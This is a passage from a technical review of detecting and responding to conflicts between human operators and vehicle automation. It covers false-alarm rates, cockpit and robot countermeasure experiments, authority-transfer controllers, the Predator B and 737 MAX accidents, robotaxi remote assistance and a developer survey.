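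False detections are seldom independent. For example, an operator who pushes the stick several times to steer around a pylon may trigger several in a row. If one false detection makes another in the next window 50% likely, requiring both before raising an alarm gives a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, and only 14% of the alarms are true. Waiting for a second detection helps most against brief disturbances, such as sensor noise, and least against an incorrect operator model.

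Sezgin's results on recorded flights show that reducing false alarms can delay detection and cause more faults to be missed. The software learned to predict the next reading in normal flight data and treated large prediction errors as a sign of a fault. One setting detected 87.2% of the flights with faults, after a median of 0.72 seconds, but gave 66 false alarms an hour, which Sezgin considers too many for unattended use. A more cautious setting cut false alarms by 88%, to 8.17 an hour, but detected 82.8% of the faulty flights, after a median of 3.38 seconds.

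With the cautious setting, 85% of the alarms were true, but 36 of the 47 flights contained a fault. If faults occurred once every 100 flying hours, the same software would give about 817 false alarms per fault, and roughly one alarm in a thousand would be true.

Forecasting gains time by allowing a warning before the problem begins. Song and Wolfe tested the value of early warnings with 46 drivers, who watched dashcam videos and indicated on which side a hazard appeared. When a beep came as the hazard began, the drivers responded 289 milliseconds later on average. When the beep came half a second before the hazard, they responded 77 milliseconds after it began, so the extra 500 milliseconds of warning made their response only 212 milliseconds faster. Their accuracy fell by about 3% compared with no warning. However, every video contained a hazard, so the drivers didn't have to consider whether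 the beep was a false alarm.

*Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* notes that an early warning becomes a false alarm if the threat then disappears. A remote operator may also be about to press the right button anyway, and the earlier the monitor issues a warning, the more often it will interrupt an operator who was about to do so.

### Testing a conflict detector

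To test a monitor, researchers need a way to establish which conflicts were real. They can stage an event, judge a recording afterwards or ask the operator, but these methods may give different answers, as they did for the unwanted climb in the ten-pilot experiment. For the tunnelling detector, the experimenters decided which participants had experienced tunnelling. It would be better if several people labelled each recording without seeing the monitor's output and the researchers reported how often the labellers disagreed.

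Some cases will remain borderline. The FAA engineers whose results Rein and colleagues reanalysed counted such cases, such as two aircraft just outside the minimum separation, as partial conflicts. A conflict detector could do the same when operator and autopilot differ by 200 feet, where a yes-or-no label would be arbitrary.

Small experiments give imprecise estimates of a detector's accuracy. A detector that caught the conflicts of all ten participants could still, at the 95% confidence level, miss up to 26% of conflicts in wider use. For false alarms, the number of hours matters more. Ten 15-minute flights without a false alarm would only rule out rates above about 1.2 an hour. Larger experiments are feasible. In *Vigilance and Automation*, Wohleber (2019) had 131 people operate several simulated drones to study fatigue and dependence on automation.

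The way researchers divide their data can also make a detector seem more accurate than it is. Successive windows from one flight overlap and resemble each other, so a detector trained on some of them will easily classify the rest. Sezgin therefore kept whole flights out of the training data. A monitor that models the operator also needs testing on new people, as in the later work on tunnelling.

Staged events make conflicts far more common than in service and put participants on their guard. Real operations produce few conflicts because people resolve most of them before they happen. The FAA engineers created conflicts by shifting recorded flights in time until their paths came too close. Researchers cannot shift an operator's recorded commands this way, because the operator was responding to what the automation did at that moment. They can instead stage rare events in long simulated shifts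 and measure false alarms separately in ordinary operations.

The most serious gap in the tests of the methods in earlier sections is that they do not measure lead time. Boussemart and Cummings report prediction scores, and Chiou and colleagues report mission times, but neither measures how long an operator would have had to prevent harm. Even Sezgin measures delay from the start of the fault rather than the time left before its consequences. The FAA engineers addressed this by counting an alert as a miss if it came less than a set time before the loss of separation. For an unmanned vehicle, the time budget would supply that limit.

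Shared recordings would let researchers compare detectors fairly. Sezgin used one such collection, the AirLab Failure and Anomaly flights, but it covers aircraft faults, not conflicts with an operator. Song and Wolfe used videos from a public set in which independent annotators had marked when each hazard began. They still had to exclude 20 of 261 videos, mostly because the hazard was ambiguous. A benchmark for operator conflicts would similarly need to mark when each conflict began, as well as the last moment when someone could have prevented harm. It would also need to include the vehicle's data, the operator's commands and everything on the operator's screen.

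## What the system does once a conflict is detected

A system that has detected a conflict can inform the operator, change the interface, replan the mission, transfer authority between the operator and the automation, or bring the vehicle to a safe state. The harm from a false detection depends on the response. An unnecessary takeover can send the vehicle to the wrong place, whereas a message only distracts the operator for a few seconds.

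The cause of the conflict limits how the system can respond. A message can end a knowledge conflict if the operator notices and understands it, but when goals contradict each other, one of them has to be postponed or dropped. Tessier and Dehais give the example of replanning after a failure so that the aircraft lands at the nearest emergency landing ground instead of its destination.

The safe state depends on the vehicle. A ground robot can usually stop, although stopping on a level crossing is dangerous. A quadcopter can hover until its battery runs low, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying and can at best circle at a height clear of terrain. In the lost-link procedures that Hobbs describes, the crew chooses a safe state in advance, so the choice can go out of date during a flight.

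### GHOST and the idea of removing a display

The cognitive countermeasure grew out of an experiment with ten pilots in a research flight simulator, which Dehais, Tessier and Chaudron describe in *GHOST*. One pilot was convinced that waypoint 5 was the refuelling area, although the map in the cockpit showed otherwise. When the fuel level did not rise, he assumed he had missed the waypoint and turned back. He repeated this until he ran out of fuel. The information he needed was on display throughout, so another alarm might have gone unnoticed too. The researchers instead proposed removing, for a few seconds, the instrument that held the pilot's attention, showing a short message in its place, and then explaining the problem on the central display.

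The researchers' conflict-detection software first compared the recorded flight parameters with the plan and listed every inconsistency, then kept only those that affected a condition marked as crucial for the current goal. For example, a pilot might approach an airfield in poor visibility with the flaps at setting 3 instead of 2. Both facts contradict the plan, but only the visibility counts as a conflict, because an aircraft can still land with the flaps at 3. The researchers set the limits for each pilot after an interview, so a pilot who was comfortable with larger altitude errors had a wider margin.

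In December 2002, 21 pilots with between 5 and 3,500 flying hours took part in the main experiment. Nineteen were given the task of landing at Francazal, an airfield near Toulouse, where bad weather either hid the runway until it was too late to land or hid it as they came close. The right decision was to fly back to Blagnac, the airport they had left.

| | Without countermeasures | With countermeasures |
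|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 7 | 12 |
| Returned to Blagnac | 0 | 9 |
| Landed at Francazal through a chance gap in the fog | 3 | 1 |
| Crashed | 4 | 2 |

The difference is large, but the two groups behaved differently even before any countermeasure appeared. Five of the seven unaided pilots crashed or landed after a single circuit of the airfield, whereas every pilot in the other group had flown at least two circuits before the display changed. Pilots who keep circling may be more cautious and easier to turn back. Only two unaided pilots flew more than one circuit, and both crashed, but two pilots are too few for a comparison. Dehais and colleagues do not describe how they assigned pilots to the groups.

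Of the three pilots in the aided group who failed, two said they had carried on deliberately to test the simulator. The third had circled five times before the countermeasure and said he had become obsessed with landing. He did not notice the countermeasure, which suggests that the method works less well once a pilot has been absorbed for a long time.

The wording of the message also mattered. Pilots ignored "Don't land" because they took it for a simulator fault, but they understood "Fly back to Blagnac" at once. A milder alert worked for ordinary slips, such as leaving the landing gear down. Nine pilots made such slips, and each corrected theirs immediately when the display they were watching blinked and named the error.

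### Eleven operators and a robot with a failing battery

Dehais, Causse and Tremblay (2011), in *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, tried a countermeasure on the ground robot that drove home when its battery failed. The video disappeared for one second, then a message explaining the robot's behaviour replaced it for three seconds. The video came back with the message over it for another three seconds. The robot stood still throughout.

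According to this account, the researchers randomly assigned 12 people to a control group with the ordinary interface and 11 to the countermeasure. In the control group, 8 people kept steering towards the target. All 11 people given the countermeasure noticed the failure, and 10 let the robot return. An exact test on these counts gives p ≈ 0.009, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Other accounts of the experiment give slightly different numbers. Tessier and Dehais report that the message replaced the video for four seconds and that 9 of 11 operators gave control back at once. Mercier, Tessier and Dehais (2010), in *Authority management in human-robot systems*, list 12 operators, of whom ten gave control back at once, one took 26 seconds and one was still steering after 50 seconds. The figures are consistent if the person whom Dehais, Causse and Tremblay excluded because of an eye-tracker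 problem was one of the ten, since that leaves 11 operators, nine of whom gave control back at once.

The random assignment is harder to reconcile with the 2010 account. Mercier and colleagues describe two successive experiments, with 14 and then 12 people, and do not mention randomisation. If the groups took part one after the other, a change in the briefing or equipment could explain part of the difference.

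The timing of the countermeasure is a bigger problem for an on-line monitor. In the 2011 account, the countermeasure appeared at the moment the experimenter triggered the battery failure, so the operators had no chance to miss the ordinary cues and the conflict had barely begun. The experiment shows that a very prominent explanation can prevent a conflict. Despite its weaker comparison, GHOST is better evidence that a countermeasure can interrupt a conflict that has lasted several minutes.

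The experiment also changed several things at once. The control group saw only an orange icon and two changed labels, while for the other group the video disappeared, an explanation appeared in the middle of the screen and the robot was stationary. An explanation laid over the video, without the blank second, might have worked just as well. The eye-tracking data give some support for removing the video. In the second between the video disappearing and the explanation appearing, 9 of the 11 operators looked elsewhere on the screen, 5 of them at the battery display.

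### The cost of hiding what the operator needs

The countermeasure was safe for this robot because the robot was standing still. A fixed-wing drone at 15 metres per second would fly 60 metres in the four seconds its operator had no picture. If the operator was steering around an obstacle that was not on the automation's map, the countermeasure would remove the only view of it.

Removing the picture interrupts an attentive operator unnecessarily. Four of the 12 people in the control group noticed the battery failure without help, so a third of the interruptions would have been unnecessary if that group had received the same countermeasure. Dehais and colleagues recommend the countermeasure only as a last option, when ordinary alerts have failed and the hazard is serious, such as a possible collision. They also want a reliable analysis of the situation before the system removes anything. They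 consider head-up displays especially suitable because the information on them also appears elsewhere.

A less drastic design could blank the video only when the vehicle can safely stop or hold its course, and otherwise show the message over part of the picture. The message would also have to tell the operator what the vehicle is doing. In GHOST, a prohibition with no explanation looked like a software fault, and a remote operator who loses video could blame a bad link, which is an even more familiar problem.

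### Degrees of authority

Some conflicts continue after the operator understands them. One operator in the robot experiment knew about the battery but kept steering because he thought there was enough power left. To handle such cases, Mercier and colleagues designed an authority controller, software that can change who has the right to steer.

Mercier, Tessier and Dehais, in *Détection et résolution de conflits d'autorité dans un système homme-robot*, give the fullest description. They define authority over a resource by three rights:

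- **Access** allows an agent to use the resource for one of its goals.
- **Pre-emptability** allows the agent to take the resource from the other agent at any time.
- **Control guarantee** means that the other agent cannot take the resource away while the first is using it.

An agent's control guarantee depends on what the other agent may do. If the operator can pre-empt the steering, the robot has no guarantee of keeping it. The main combinations are these:

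| Robot's right | Operator's right | What happens | Who has a control guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Pre-emptability | The operator can take over at any time | Operator |
| Access | Access | Each waits until the other lets go | Whoever is steering |
| Pre-emptability | Access | The robot can take over at any time | Robot |
| Pre-emptability | Pre-emptability | Each can take over from the other indefinitely | Nobody |

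In two further combinations, one agent has no access. The last row of the table describes the original robot experiment, a situation that Mercier and colleagues call competition and consider inefficient or even dangerous. Two agents with only access can't compete in this way, but if one refuses to let go, the other is stuck.

The controller represents the robot's plan as a graph of everything the plan depends on. To reach a waypoint, for instance, the robot needs energy, a position estimate, the steering and a safe distance from obstacles. A conflict appears in this graph when two agents are using a resource that only one can use at a time, or when a resource the plan needs has disappeared, as energy does when the battery fails.

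The controller then works through three steps:

1. It asks the robot's planner for a new plan that keeps all the goals and leaves everyone's authority unchanged.
2. If no such plan exists, it lets the planner consider changes of authority.
3. If that fails too, the planner gives up one or more goals.

Suppose the robot is driving to a waypoint and the operator, who has the right to pre-empt the steering, takes the joystick. Both agents now need the steering, but their goals can both be met if the operator drives and the robot resumes its trip once the joystick is free, so neither agent's authority has to change. The operator then drives too close to an obstacle. No plan under the existing rights restores the safe distance, so the controller gives the robot the right to pre-empt the steering and reduces the operator's right from pre-emption to access. The robot backs away from the obstacle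 and releases the steering.

This scheme prevents an endless struggle, because only one agent can now interrupt the other. But authority does not automatically revert after the emergency. In the example, the operator can drive again, but the robot keeps the right to interrupt. The next takeover could surprise an operator who does not know about this change, so the controller might cause a new knowledge conflict while ending an authority conflict.

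The controller also has no independent way to check whether the operator or the automation is right. It changes authority when doing so makes a workable plan possible, and the quality of that plan depends on the accuracy of the constraints and sensor readings behind it. Mercier and colleagues leave the criteria for gaining and losing authority, which they call "meta-authority", to future work.

Their experiment tested the countermeasure more than the transfer of authority. The plan for the failing battery gave the robot priority over the steering, yet two operators kept steering for 26 and 50 seconds, so the robot apparently did not enforce its priority. Mercier and colleagues still planned to test whether the robot could adapt to an unexpected takeover, or take control when the operator stopped acting.

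### Choosing a response when the operator's state is hidden

The authority controller treats each resource as either present or absent, but whether an operator is paying attention is usually uncertain. A mixed-observability Markov decision process represents this uncertainty directly. The state of the system has a visible part x, such as the vehicle's position and battery level, and a hidden part y, such as whether the operator is attentive. The model also includes

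- the possible actions a
- the probability P(x′, y′ | x, y, a) of reaching a new state
- the observations o, such as a glance at the battery display, and their probabilities P(o | x′, y′, a)
- a reward R(x, y, a), which is negative for a cost.

Because y is hidden, the software keeps a belief b(y), a probability for each possible state of the operator. After an action and an observation, it updates the belief with

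b′(y′) ∝ P(o | x′, y′, a) Σ_y P(x′, y′ | x, y, a) b(y).

It then looks for the policy, a rule that assigns an action to every combination of x and b, with the highest expected total reward,

E[Σ_t γᵗ R(x_t, y_t, a_t)],

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Separating the visible part saves a great deal of computation. With 100 vehicle states and 2 operator states, a model that treats everything as hidden has to spread its belief over 200 combinations. Here the belief covers only the operator's two states.

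In an invented example, a robot's battery is failing, and the software gives a probability of 0.1 that the operator is tunnelled. The operator does not look at the battery display. This has a probability of 0.9 for a tunnelled operator and 0.25 for an attentive one. If the operator's state does not change in the meantime, the new probability of tunnelling is

0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.25) ≈ 0.29.

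The next table gives each response a cost for an attentive operator, followed by its cost for a tunnelled one.

| Response | Battery low | Expected cost | Battery nearly empty | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary message | 1 / 20 | 6.4 | 1 / 100 | 29.3 |
| Remove the video and explain | 5 / 7 | **5.6** | 5 / 30 | 12.1 |
| Take over | 10 / 10 | 10 | 10 / 10 | **10** |

For the same belief about the operator, the best choice is the countermeasure when the battery is low and a takeover when it is nearly empty. The takeover would still be unnecessary about seven times in ten, but it is the best choice because, in the model, a dead battery is much worse than an unnecessary takeover.

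This table covers only a single step. The full model also accounts for what the software could learn by waiting. Sending an ordinary message first may be worthwhile if it leaves enough time for a stronger response, because the operator's reaction would show whether one is needed.

The result depends largely on the assigned costs. If taking over from an attentive operator cost 15 instead of 10, the expected cost of a takeover would rise to 13.6, and the countermeasure would be the better choice even with a nearly empty battery. Mercier and colleagues object to earlier Markov models for transferring decisions between robots and people because these models need a value for every possible strategy, and they consider such values subjective. Their own controller does not need these values, but only because someone has already decided which constraints justify a change of authority.

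At ISAE, Thibault Gateau, Caroline Chanel, Nicolas Drougard and their colleagues have applied decision models of this kind to human-robot missions, using eye tracking and other physiological measurements as evidence about the operator. A classifier that mistakes concentration for tunnelling would therefore affect the choice of action as well as the alarm. The model's belief about the operator's state limits the effect of such errors only if the model includes realistic error rates for the classifier.

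### Switching modes on a short prediction

Some responses depend mainly on what the vehicle is about to do. In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (human-centred cyber-physical systems), Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) designed a supervisory automaton, a controller with a fixed set of modes and rules for moving between them. Their example is a car following another in a single lane.

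The controller uses two measures. Headway is the gap between the cars divided by the speed of the following car, and time to collision is the gap divided by the difference in speed. A car doing 20 metres per second, 24 metres behind one doing 15, has a headway of 1.2 seconds and a time to collision of 4.8 seconds. The researchers give 1.5 and 2 seconds as examples of minimum values. At each step, the controller predicts one or two steps ahead and selects a mode:

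- In *nominal* mode, it passes on the driver's acceleration unchanged.
- In *advisory* mode, it prompts the driver to check the headway again.
- In *intervention* mode, it overrides the driver and brakes.

The controller has separate thresholds for warning and braking, so it gives a hint when the risk is mild and takes over only when the risk is serious. It returns to a lower mode once the danger has passed.

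The driver in this study was a computer model built in ACT-R, a program that imitates human perception, memory and decisions in steps of about 50 milliseconds. A learning algorithm reduced its behaviour to 13 states and 52 transitions. A second program then treated the drive as a game between controller and driver and searched for a strategy that would keep the cars apart whatever the simplified driver did. The strategy is guaranteed to work only for behaviour that the simplified model can produce. Hajnorouzi and colleagues had not yet applied their procedure for correcting that model when it is too simple. Their method of finding strategies also assumes full knowledge of a person's cognitive state, which they acknowledge is largely unobservable.

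A published extract from the simulation also contains lines that don't match the rules. In two of the three lines marked "Safe, no action", the car accelerates even though the driver model chose to brake or keep a steady speed. The mismatch may come from when the program recorded each value, but in a real vehicle it would itself be a disagreement between the operator's command and the vehicle's action.

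### Which studies closed the loop

In a closed loop, software detects a conflict during the mission and triggers a response, and a human operator reacts to that response. Most of the evidence lacks at least one of these parts.

| Study | Who or what detected the problem | Who or what triggered the response | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GHOST | Software, during the flight | A person at another computer | Pilots in a simulator |
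| Robot countermeasure, 2011 account | Nobody, because the failure was staged | The experimenter, together with the failure | 11 people, real robot |
| Robot countermeasure, 2010 account | The authority controller | The authority controller | 12 people, real robot |
| Supervisory automaton | Software, during the simulation | Software | Simulated driver |
| Control switcher of Chiou and colleagues | Software, during the mission | Software | 12 people, real robot |

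GHOST came close to a closed loop, but the software reported the conflicts it detected to a person, who prepared and triggered the countermeasures. That person could also see how the pilot was flying and choose a suitable moment, so the results do not show how well an automatic trigger would have worked. Dehais, Tessier and Chaudron named developing one as their next step.

The two accounts of the robot experiment differ on what triggered the countermeasure. According to Mercier and colleagues, the authority controller sent it, and eye tracking showed that the operator had not seen the relevant information. But if the countermeasure appeared at the same moment as the failure, as in the 2011 account, no operator could have seen that information yet, so eye tracking could not have distinguished operators who would miss it from those who would notice it. Tessier and Dehais still described the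 closed loop as further work in 2012, which fits the 2011 account better.

A system that triggers a countermeasure only when the operator has not looked at an alert would also miss some conflicts. One of the 14 operators Mercier and colleagues list from the first robot experiment looked at the battery display but kept steering for 50 seconds without understanding why the robot was leaving.

The control switcher ran the full loop from detection to response with people and a real robot, but it reacted to poor progress rather than to a conflict. Its false detections started the struggles for control described earlier.

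### Who has the last word

Researchers disagree about what should happen when the operator and the automation conflict and neither yields. One position gives the operator final authority in every case. Wen, for example, holds that AI should not at present rank above the human. The operator can take in the whole situation and may know things that no sensor measures, but Tessier and Dehais note that performance suffers when the operator reacts slowly or wrongly. Final authority would also have prevented the automation from overriding the GHOST pilots who kept trying to land in fog.

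Others would let the automation take over when too little time remains for a person to respond. Some aircraft already do this when a command would take them outside their safe limits. The automation reacts faster than a person, which can matter given the slow responses in the time budget. But operators can then no longer intervene when they believe the automation is wrong, which may be when they most need to.

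Tessier and Dehais favour a third arrangement, in which authority goes to the agent that is more capable in the current context. This avoids a fixed ranking, but someone or something has to judge which agent that is. If a monitor wrongly rates the operator as less capable, the operator also loses the authority needed to correct the error.

The three positions lead to different outcomes when a detection is false. Suppose a drone is inspecting the underside of a bridge over a river, three metres below the deck. Spray on its downward range sensor produces a reading that the water is about to reach the drone. The automation commands a climb of one metre per second, but the operator can see that the river is calm and holds the drone at its current height.

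- With final human authority, the drone stays where it is, and the operator has to deal with an unnecessary alarm.
- With automatic takeover, the false reading leaves almost no time, so the automation acts at once and the drone hits the deck three seconds later. Busy pilots took 4.8 seconds on average to respond even to a perfect alert.
- With authority by context, the outcome depends on the evidence. If the system uses only the range sensor, it gives control to the automation. If it also checks the barometric altitude, which has not changed, it can leave control with the operator.

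Mercier and colleagues' controller could fail in the same way as automatic takeover. The false reading would remove the safe distance from the controller's graph, the planner would find that only the automation could restore it, and the automation would gain authority. But if the reading were correct and the operator had not noticed the rising water, giving the operator final authority would result in the loss of the drone.

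A mistake about the operator leads to similar results. If the monitor misclassifies an operator's concentration as attentional tunnelling, a system that gives the human final authority may interrupt the inspection, while one that assigns authority by context may take control away from the operator.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when automation acts repeatedly on faulty data. A function called MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high relative to the airflow. MCAS used only one sensor at a time, and on Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, that sensor was wrong. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots raised it using switches on the control wheel, and a few seconds later MCAS started again. The crew countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, a faulty sensor reading activated MCAS on Ethiopian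 Airlines flight 302, which crashed, killing 157 people.

The pilots formally had final authority, because they could reverse each trim movement MCAS made and could disable the electric trim with two cut-out switches. In Mercier and colleagues' terms, both agents could pre-empt the trim, and neither had a control guarantee until somebody used those switches. But final authority is of little use to an operator who doesn't know how to exercise it or lacks the strength or time to do so. The Lion Air crew had to work out what was happening before they could use the switches, and Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals. The Ethiopian crew used the switches, but then could not move the trim by hand and apparently turned the electric trim back on.

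Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares two sensors, acts only once for each event, and cannot push harder than the pilots can counter with the control column. These limits also suit a remotely operated vehicle. The automation could take over in an emergency if an independent measurement confirms the danger, but would not start again after an operator deliberately overrode it. In the bridge example, checking the barometric altitude would have prevented the climb.

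However, the override has to reach the vehicle. A one-second satellite delay uses up a third of the time before the drone hits the deck, and if the link fails, the operator cannot override the automation at all. Even a vehicle designed to give the operator final authority therefore needs rules for what its automation may do alone and for how the operator regains control when the link returns.

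## Accidents, current practice and rules for remote operators

On 25 April 2006, a Predator B drone crashed near Nogales, Arizona. Its pilot had accidentally shut off the fuel, then left the aircraft to a lost-link procedure that needed a running engine. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, obtained recordings from the control station that are accurate to the second. They show what an on-line monitor could have detected and when.

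### A lever with two functions

The aircraft, which had a 66-foot wingspan, was patrolling the border at night for US Customs and Border Protection. According to the NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007), its control station had two nearly identical consoles, normally one for the pilot and one for the camera operator. Each had a lever whose function depended on whether that console was controlling the aircraft. On the console that controlled the aircraft, the forward position supplied fuel to the engine and the middle position cut it off. On the other console, the lever adjusted the camera's iris and was usually in the middle position, which locked the iris.

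Shortly after the pilot began his second shift, his console froze. He moved to the camera console and transferred control to it. The checklist required a pilot at each console and matched levers before the transfer, but he was in a hurry and skipped it, so the camera console's lever was still in the middle.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 03:32:57 | Control passes to the camera console |
| 03:32:58 | Lever is in the stop position |
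| 03:33:01 | Engine-out warning appears on the pilot's display |
| 03:33:15 | Camera video stops |
| 03:35:03 | All telemetry and video stop |

The pilot noticed that the aircraft was losing altitude but did not know why. An alarm sounded, but the station used the same tone for every warning, and a technician thought it meant the satellite link had failed. The technician recalled the pilot saying that the second console had frozen too. The pilot's guess was plausible, because the station's log listed 16 console lockups since the previous December.

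They switched off the ground transmitter so that the aircraft would start its lost-link procedure, which the pilot expected to make it climb to 15,000 feet. Without engine power, the aircraft sank below the antenna's line of sight and hit a hillside. Nobody was hurt, but the NTSB's *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (2007) puts the crash within 100 yards of a house.

This was a knowledge conflict. The pilot wanted to keep the aircraft flying and the automation was designed to do the same, but the pilot did not know his lever was commanding the opposite. The aircraft could normally restart its engine automatically, but not with the lever in that position.

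### What a monitor could have used

The clearest evidence of the conflict was available one second after the transfer, when the aircraft was in flight under the control of a console whose lever was set to stop the engine. Software could have flagged this combination three seconds before the engine-out warning. It could also have checked the lever before allowing the transfer, which would have prevented the conflict. Neither check needs data from the frozen console, and the only operator model they need is the assumption that a pilot who changes consoles does not mean to stop the engine.

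Several methods from earlier sections could have detected the problem. Pizziol and colleagues' Petri net pattern includes a variant in which one action changes a second setting without the operator noticing. Here, the transfer moved control to the other console, as the pilot intended, but also closed the fuel valve. A search at the design stage could have found this side effect if the engineer had included both of the lever's functions in the net. During the flight, a program like Callantine's could have detected that the pilot was starting the transfer without first matching the levers. Lesire and Tessier's check would have flagged the stopped engine as a state that the normal procedure does not allow.

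Comparing steering commands would not have revealed the conflict, because the lever and the autopilot were acting on different controls. Eye tracking was not needed to detect the conflict, but it might have helped a system choose how to alert the pilot by showing whether he had looked at the engine warning.

The accident also shows the risk of assuming that an operator understands the system as the manual describes it. The pilot had 519 hours on the older Predator A, whose console has no such lever to match, and 27 on the Predator B. The NTSB found no record that he had been specifically trained to switch between consoles. After he missed the lever, his next actions made sense for someone who believed the consoles had failed. Software that could attribute those actions only to a missed message would have misidentified his mistake.

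There was time for a better warning to work. The engine-out warning appeared 122 seconds before the telemetry stopped, and even the slowest pilot in the ten-pilot experiment began to respond to the autopilot's disconnection within 37 seconds. Moving the lever would have taken a moment, although nobody can say whether the engine would have restarted in time. An instructor who should have been in the control station arrived shortly after the technician switched off the transmitter and saw that the controls were in the wrong positions.

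The recordings also contained a second possible conflict. The pilot who had prepared the mission had set an initial lost-link altitude of 9,000 feet, while the accident pilot and the air traffic controllers expected 15,000. According to the NTSB, an aircraft already above its lost-link altitude skips the climb and heads for a waypoint at that altitude. So even with a working engine, the drone might have descended when the pilot and controllers expected it to stay high. Software could have forecast this conflict before take-off by comparing the setting with the 14,000 to 16,000 feet that the flight's authorisation allowed.

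The NTSB named the skipped checklist and the absent instructor as the probable cause, with the repeated lockups, poor maintenance and weak oversight as contributing factors. Its 22 recommendations include preventing accidental engine shutdowns, ranking warnings by urgency and having a backup pilot available. The NTSB did not recommend software that estimates what the pilot knows. That was sensible for this accident, because a simple lock on the transfer would have been cheaper and more reliable. A conflict monitor is more useful for combinations that nobody has thought to block.

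Lost-link logic can still take over an engine seconds after a pilot's command. According to the U.S. Air Force, an MQ-9 in a 2023 landing accident lost its uplink three seconds after the pilot had moved the throttle to ground idle, and the aircraft's automation then controlled the engine setting. The link failure triggered a beep and a red message for the crew. The Air Force valued the loss at $21.5 million.

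### Robotaxis that ask for advice

Robotaxi companies divide authority between the vehicle and remote staff in two ways. In remote advice, a person answers a question sent by the vehicle, but the automation keeps driving and may reject the answer. In remote driving, the person controls the vehicle directly.

Waymo's remote staff mainly give advice. *Advice not control the role of remote assistance*, published by Waymo, explains that they respond to requests from the automated driving system, which can use or reject their suggestions. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about 70 of these agents are on duty at any time for some 3,000 vehicles. With about 43 vehicles each, the agents cannot watch them all, so a vehicle has to detect for itself when it needs help. Only a US-based response team may move a stopped vehicle, according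 to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

This arrangement can also cause stoppages when many vehicles need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's vehicles sent so many requests about dark traffic lights that some vehicles had to wait for answers, which added to the congestion. They waited because they had left a decision to people who were too busy to make it, not because operator and automation disagreed.

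These services come closest to conflict detection when a vehicle rejects a person's advice, because it compares the advice with its own picture of the road. In early 2026, Senator Edward Markey, who wants federal oversight of remote staff, questioned seven US companies about this, and all seven said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Zoox, for example, said its robotaxi would not act on guidance based on outdated images if it conflicted with reality or created a safety risk.

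A Waymo case casts doubt on these assurances. Markey's office cites an NTSB investigation, which found that a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. A measure of disagreement between the agent and the automation might have stayed at zero, because both were following the same plan once the vehicle had accepted the information. To prevent the mistake, the vehicle would have had to check that information against independent evidence, such as its own detection of the stop sign.

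One case does not show how often this happens. None of the seven companies would tell Markey how often their remote staff help, so outsiders cannot calculate what share of advice is wrong or how much of it the vehicles reject.

The companies' average one-way delays range from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. Waymo reports medians of about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad. When operators give advice, the time they take to understand the scene may matter more than either delay. If an operator takes five seconds to answer and a bus puts out its stop sign during that time, the answer can be out of date by the time it is sent.

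### Crashes under remote driving

Tesla told Markey that it allows its remote staff to drive a vehicle at up to 10 miles per hour, but it did not give him a figure for delay. With an assumed delay of 300 milliseconds each way, a car at that speed would travel about 2.7 metres between an event and the arrival of the operator's command, even if the operator reacted instantly.

Tesla has reported three crashes in which a remote operator was driving. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two in Austin, one in July 2025 and one in January 2026, both with a safety monitor behind the wheel and no passengers. In the July crash, the safety monitor had asked for help, and the remote operator took over, sped up, and drove the car over a kerb and into a metal fence.

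The third crash happened in Houston in May 2026 (Electrek, *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows*, 2026). A car had stopped at a dead end and needed help to get out. Under remote operation, it drove onto a grassy slope and hit a tree stump. Tesla formally recorded this crash as remote operation in its filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. It had not done so for the first two crashes, so a search of the filings for that label would miss them.

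Without the number of remotely driven miles, these crashes do not give an accident rate, but they show that taking over a stuck vehicle has its own risks. The automation had asked for help or stopped, so it might have had no plan to compare with the operator's commands. A barrier like the one Sambhus and colleagues used does not need such a plan. It could have slowed the car near the fence or the stump if the sensors had detected them.

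### What developers monitor

Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues (2025), in *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development*, asked developers how they check autonomous components at runtime. They collected the answers between April and June 2019, so the survey describes practice before today's robotaxi services. Of the respondents who named their industry, 40% worked on space systems and only 9% on cars. The two questions about monitoring and errors each had 34 respondents, who could choose several answers.

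| Question | Most common answers |
|---|---|
| How do you monitor the component? | Values and ranges of variables, 29% |
| | Requirements, 21% |
| | Whether commanded actions had the intended result, 16% |
| What happens after a violation or error? | Notify the operator, 30% |
| | Hand control to the operator, 20% |
| | Autonomous action, 16% |
| | Adapt the mission autonomously, 14% |
| | Treat it as a system failure, 14% |
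| | Take control away from the operator, 3% |

Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues describe these figures as percentages of respondents, but they are probably percentages of answers. The six responses to an error add up to 97%, and other answers that some respondents gave would bring the total to about 100%. If respondents could choose several answers and the figures counted respondents, the total would normally be well above 100%, as it is for another question in the same survey.

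The survey does not show how many developers use each response, because the total number of answers is not stated. If each of the 34 developers had chosen two responses, 30% of the 68 answers would be about 20, which would mean that nearly 60% of the developers notify the operator.

The three most common monitoring methods all check the automation or the vehicle. The third could reveal some conflicts, for example if an operator orders a drone to hold its altitude and the drone climbs. But the survey's questions were about errors by autonomous components, not disagreements with people, so we can't tell from it how many systems detect human-machine conflict. Developers rated human-computer interaction as a moderate or major difficulty for only 9% of components, compared with 67% for system complexity. The low figure may mean that they had few problems with human-computer interaction or that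 they didn't test for them.

### Extending a self-adaptation loop to drone teams

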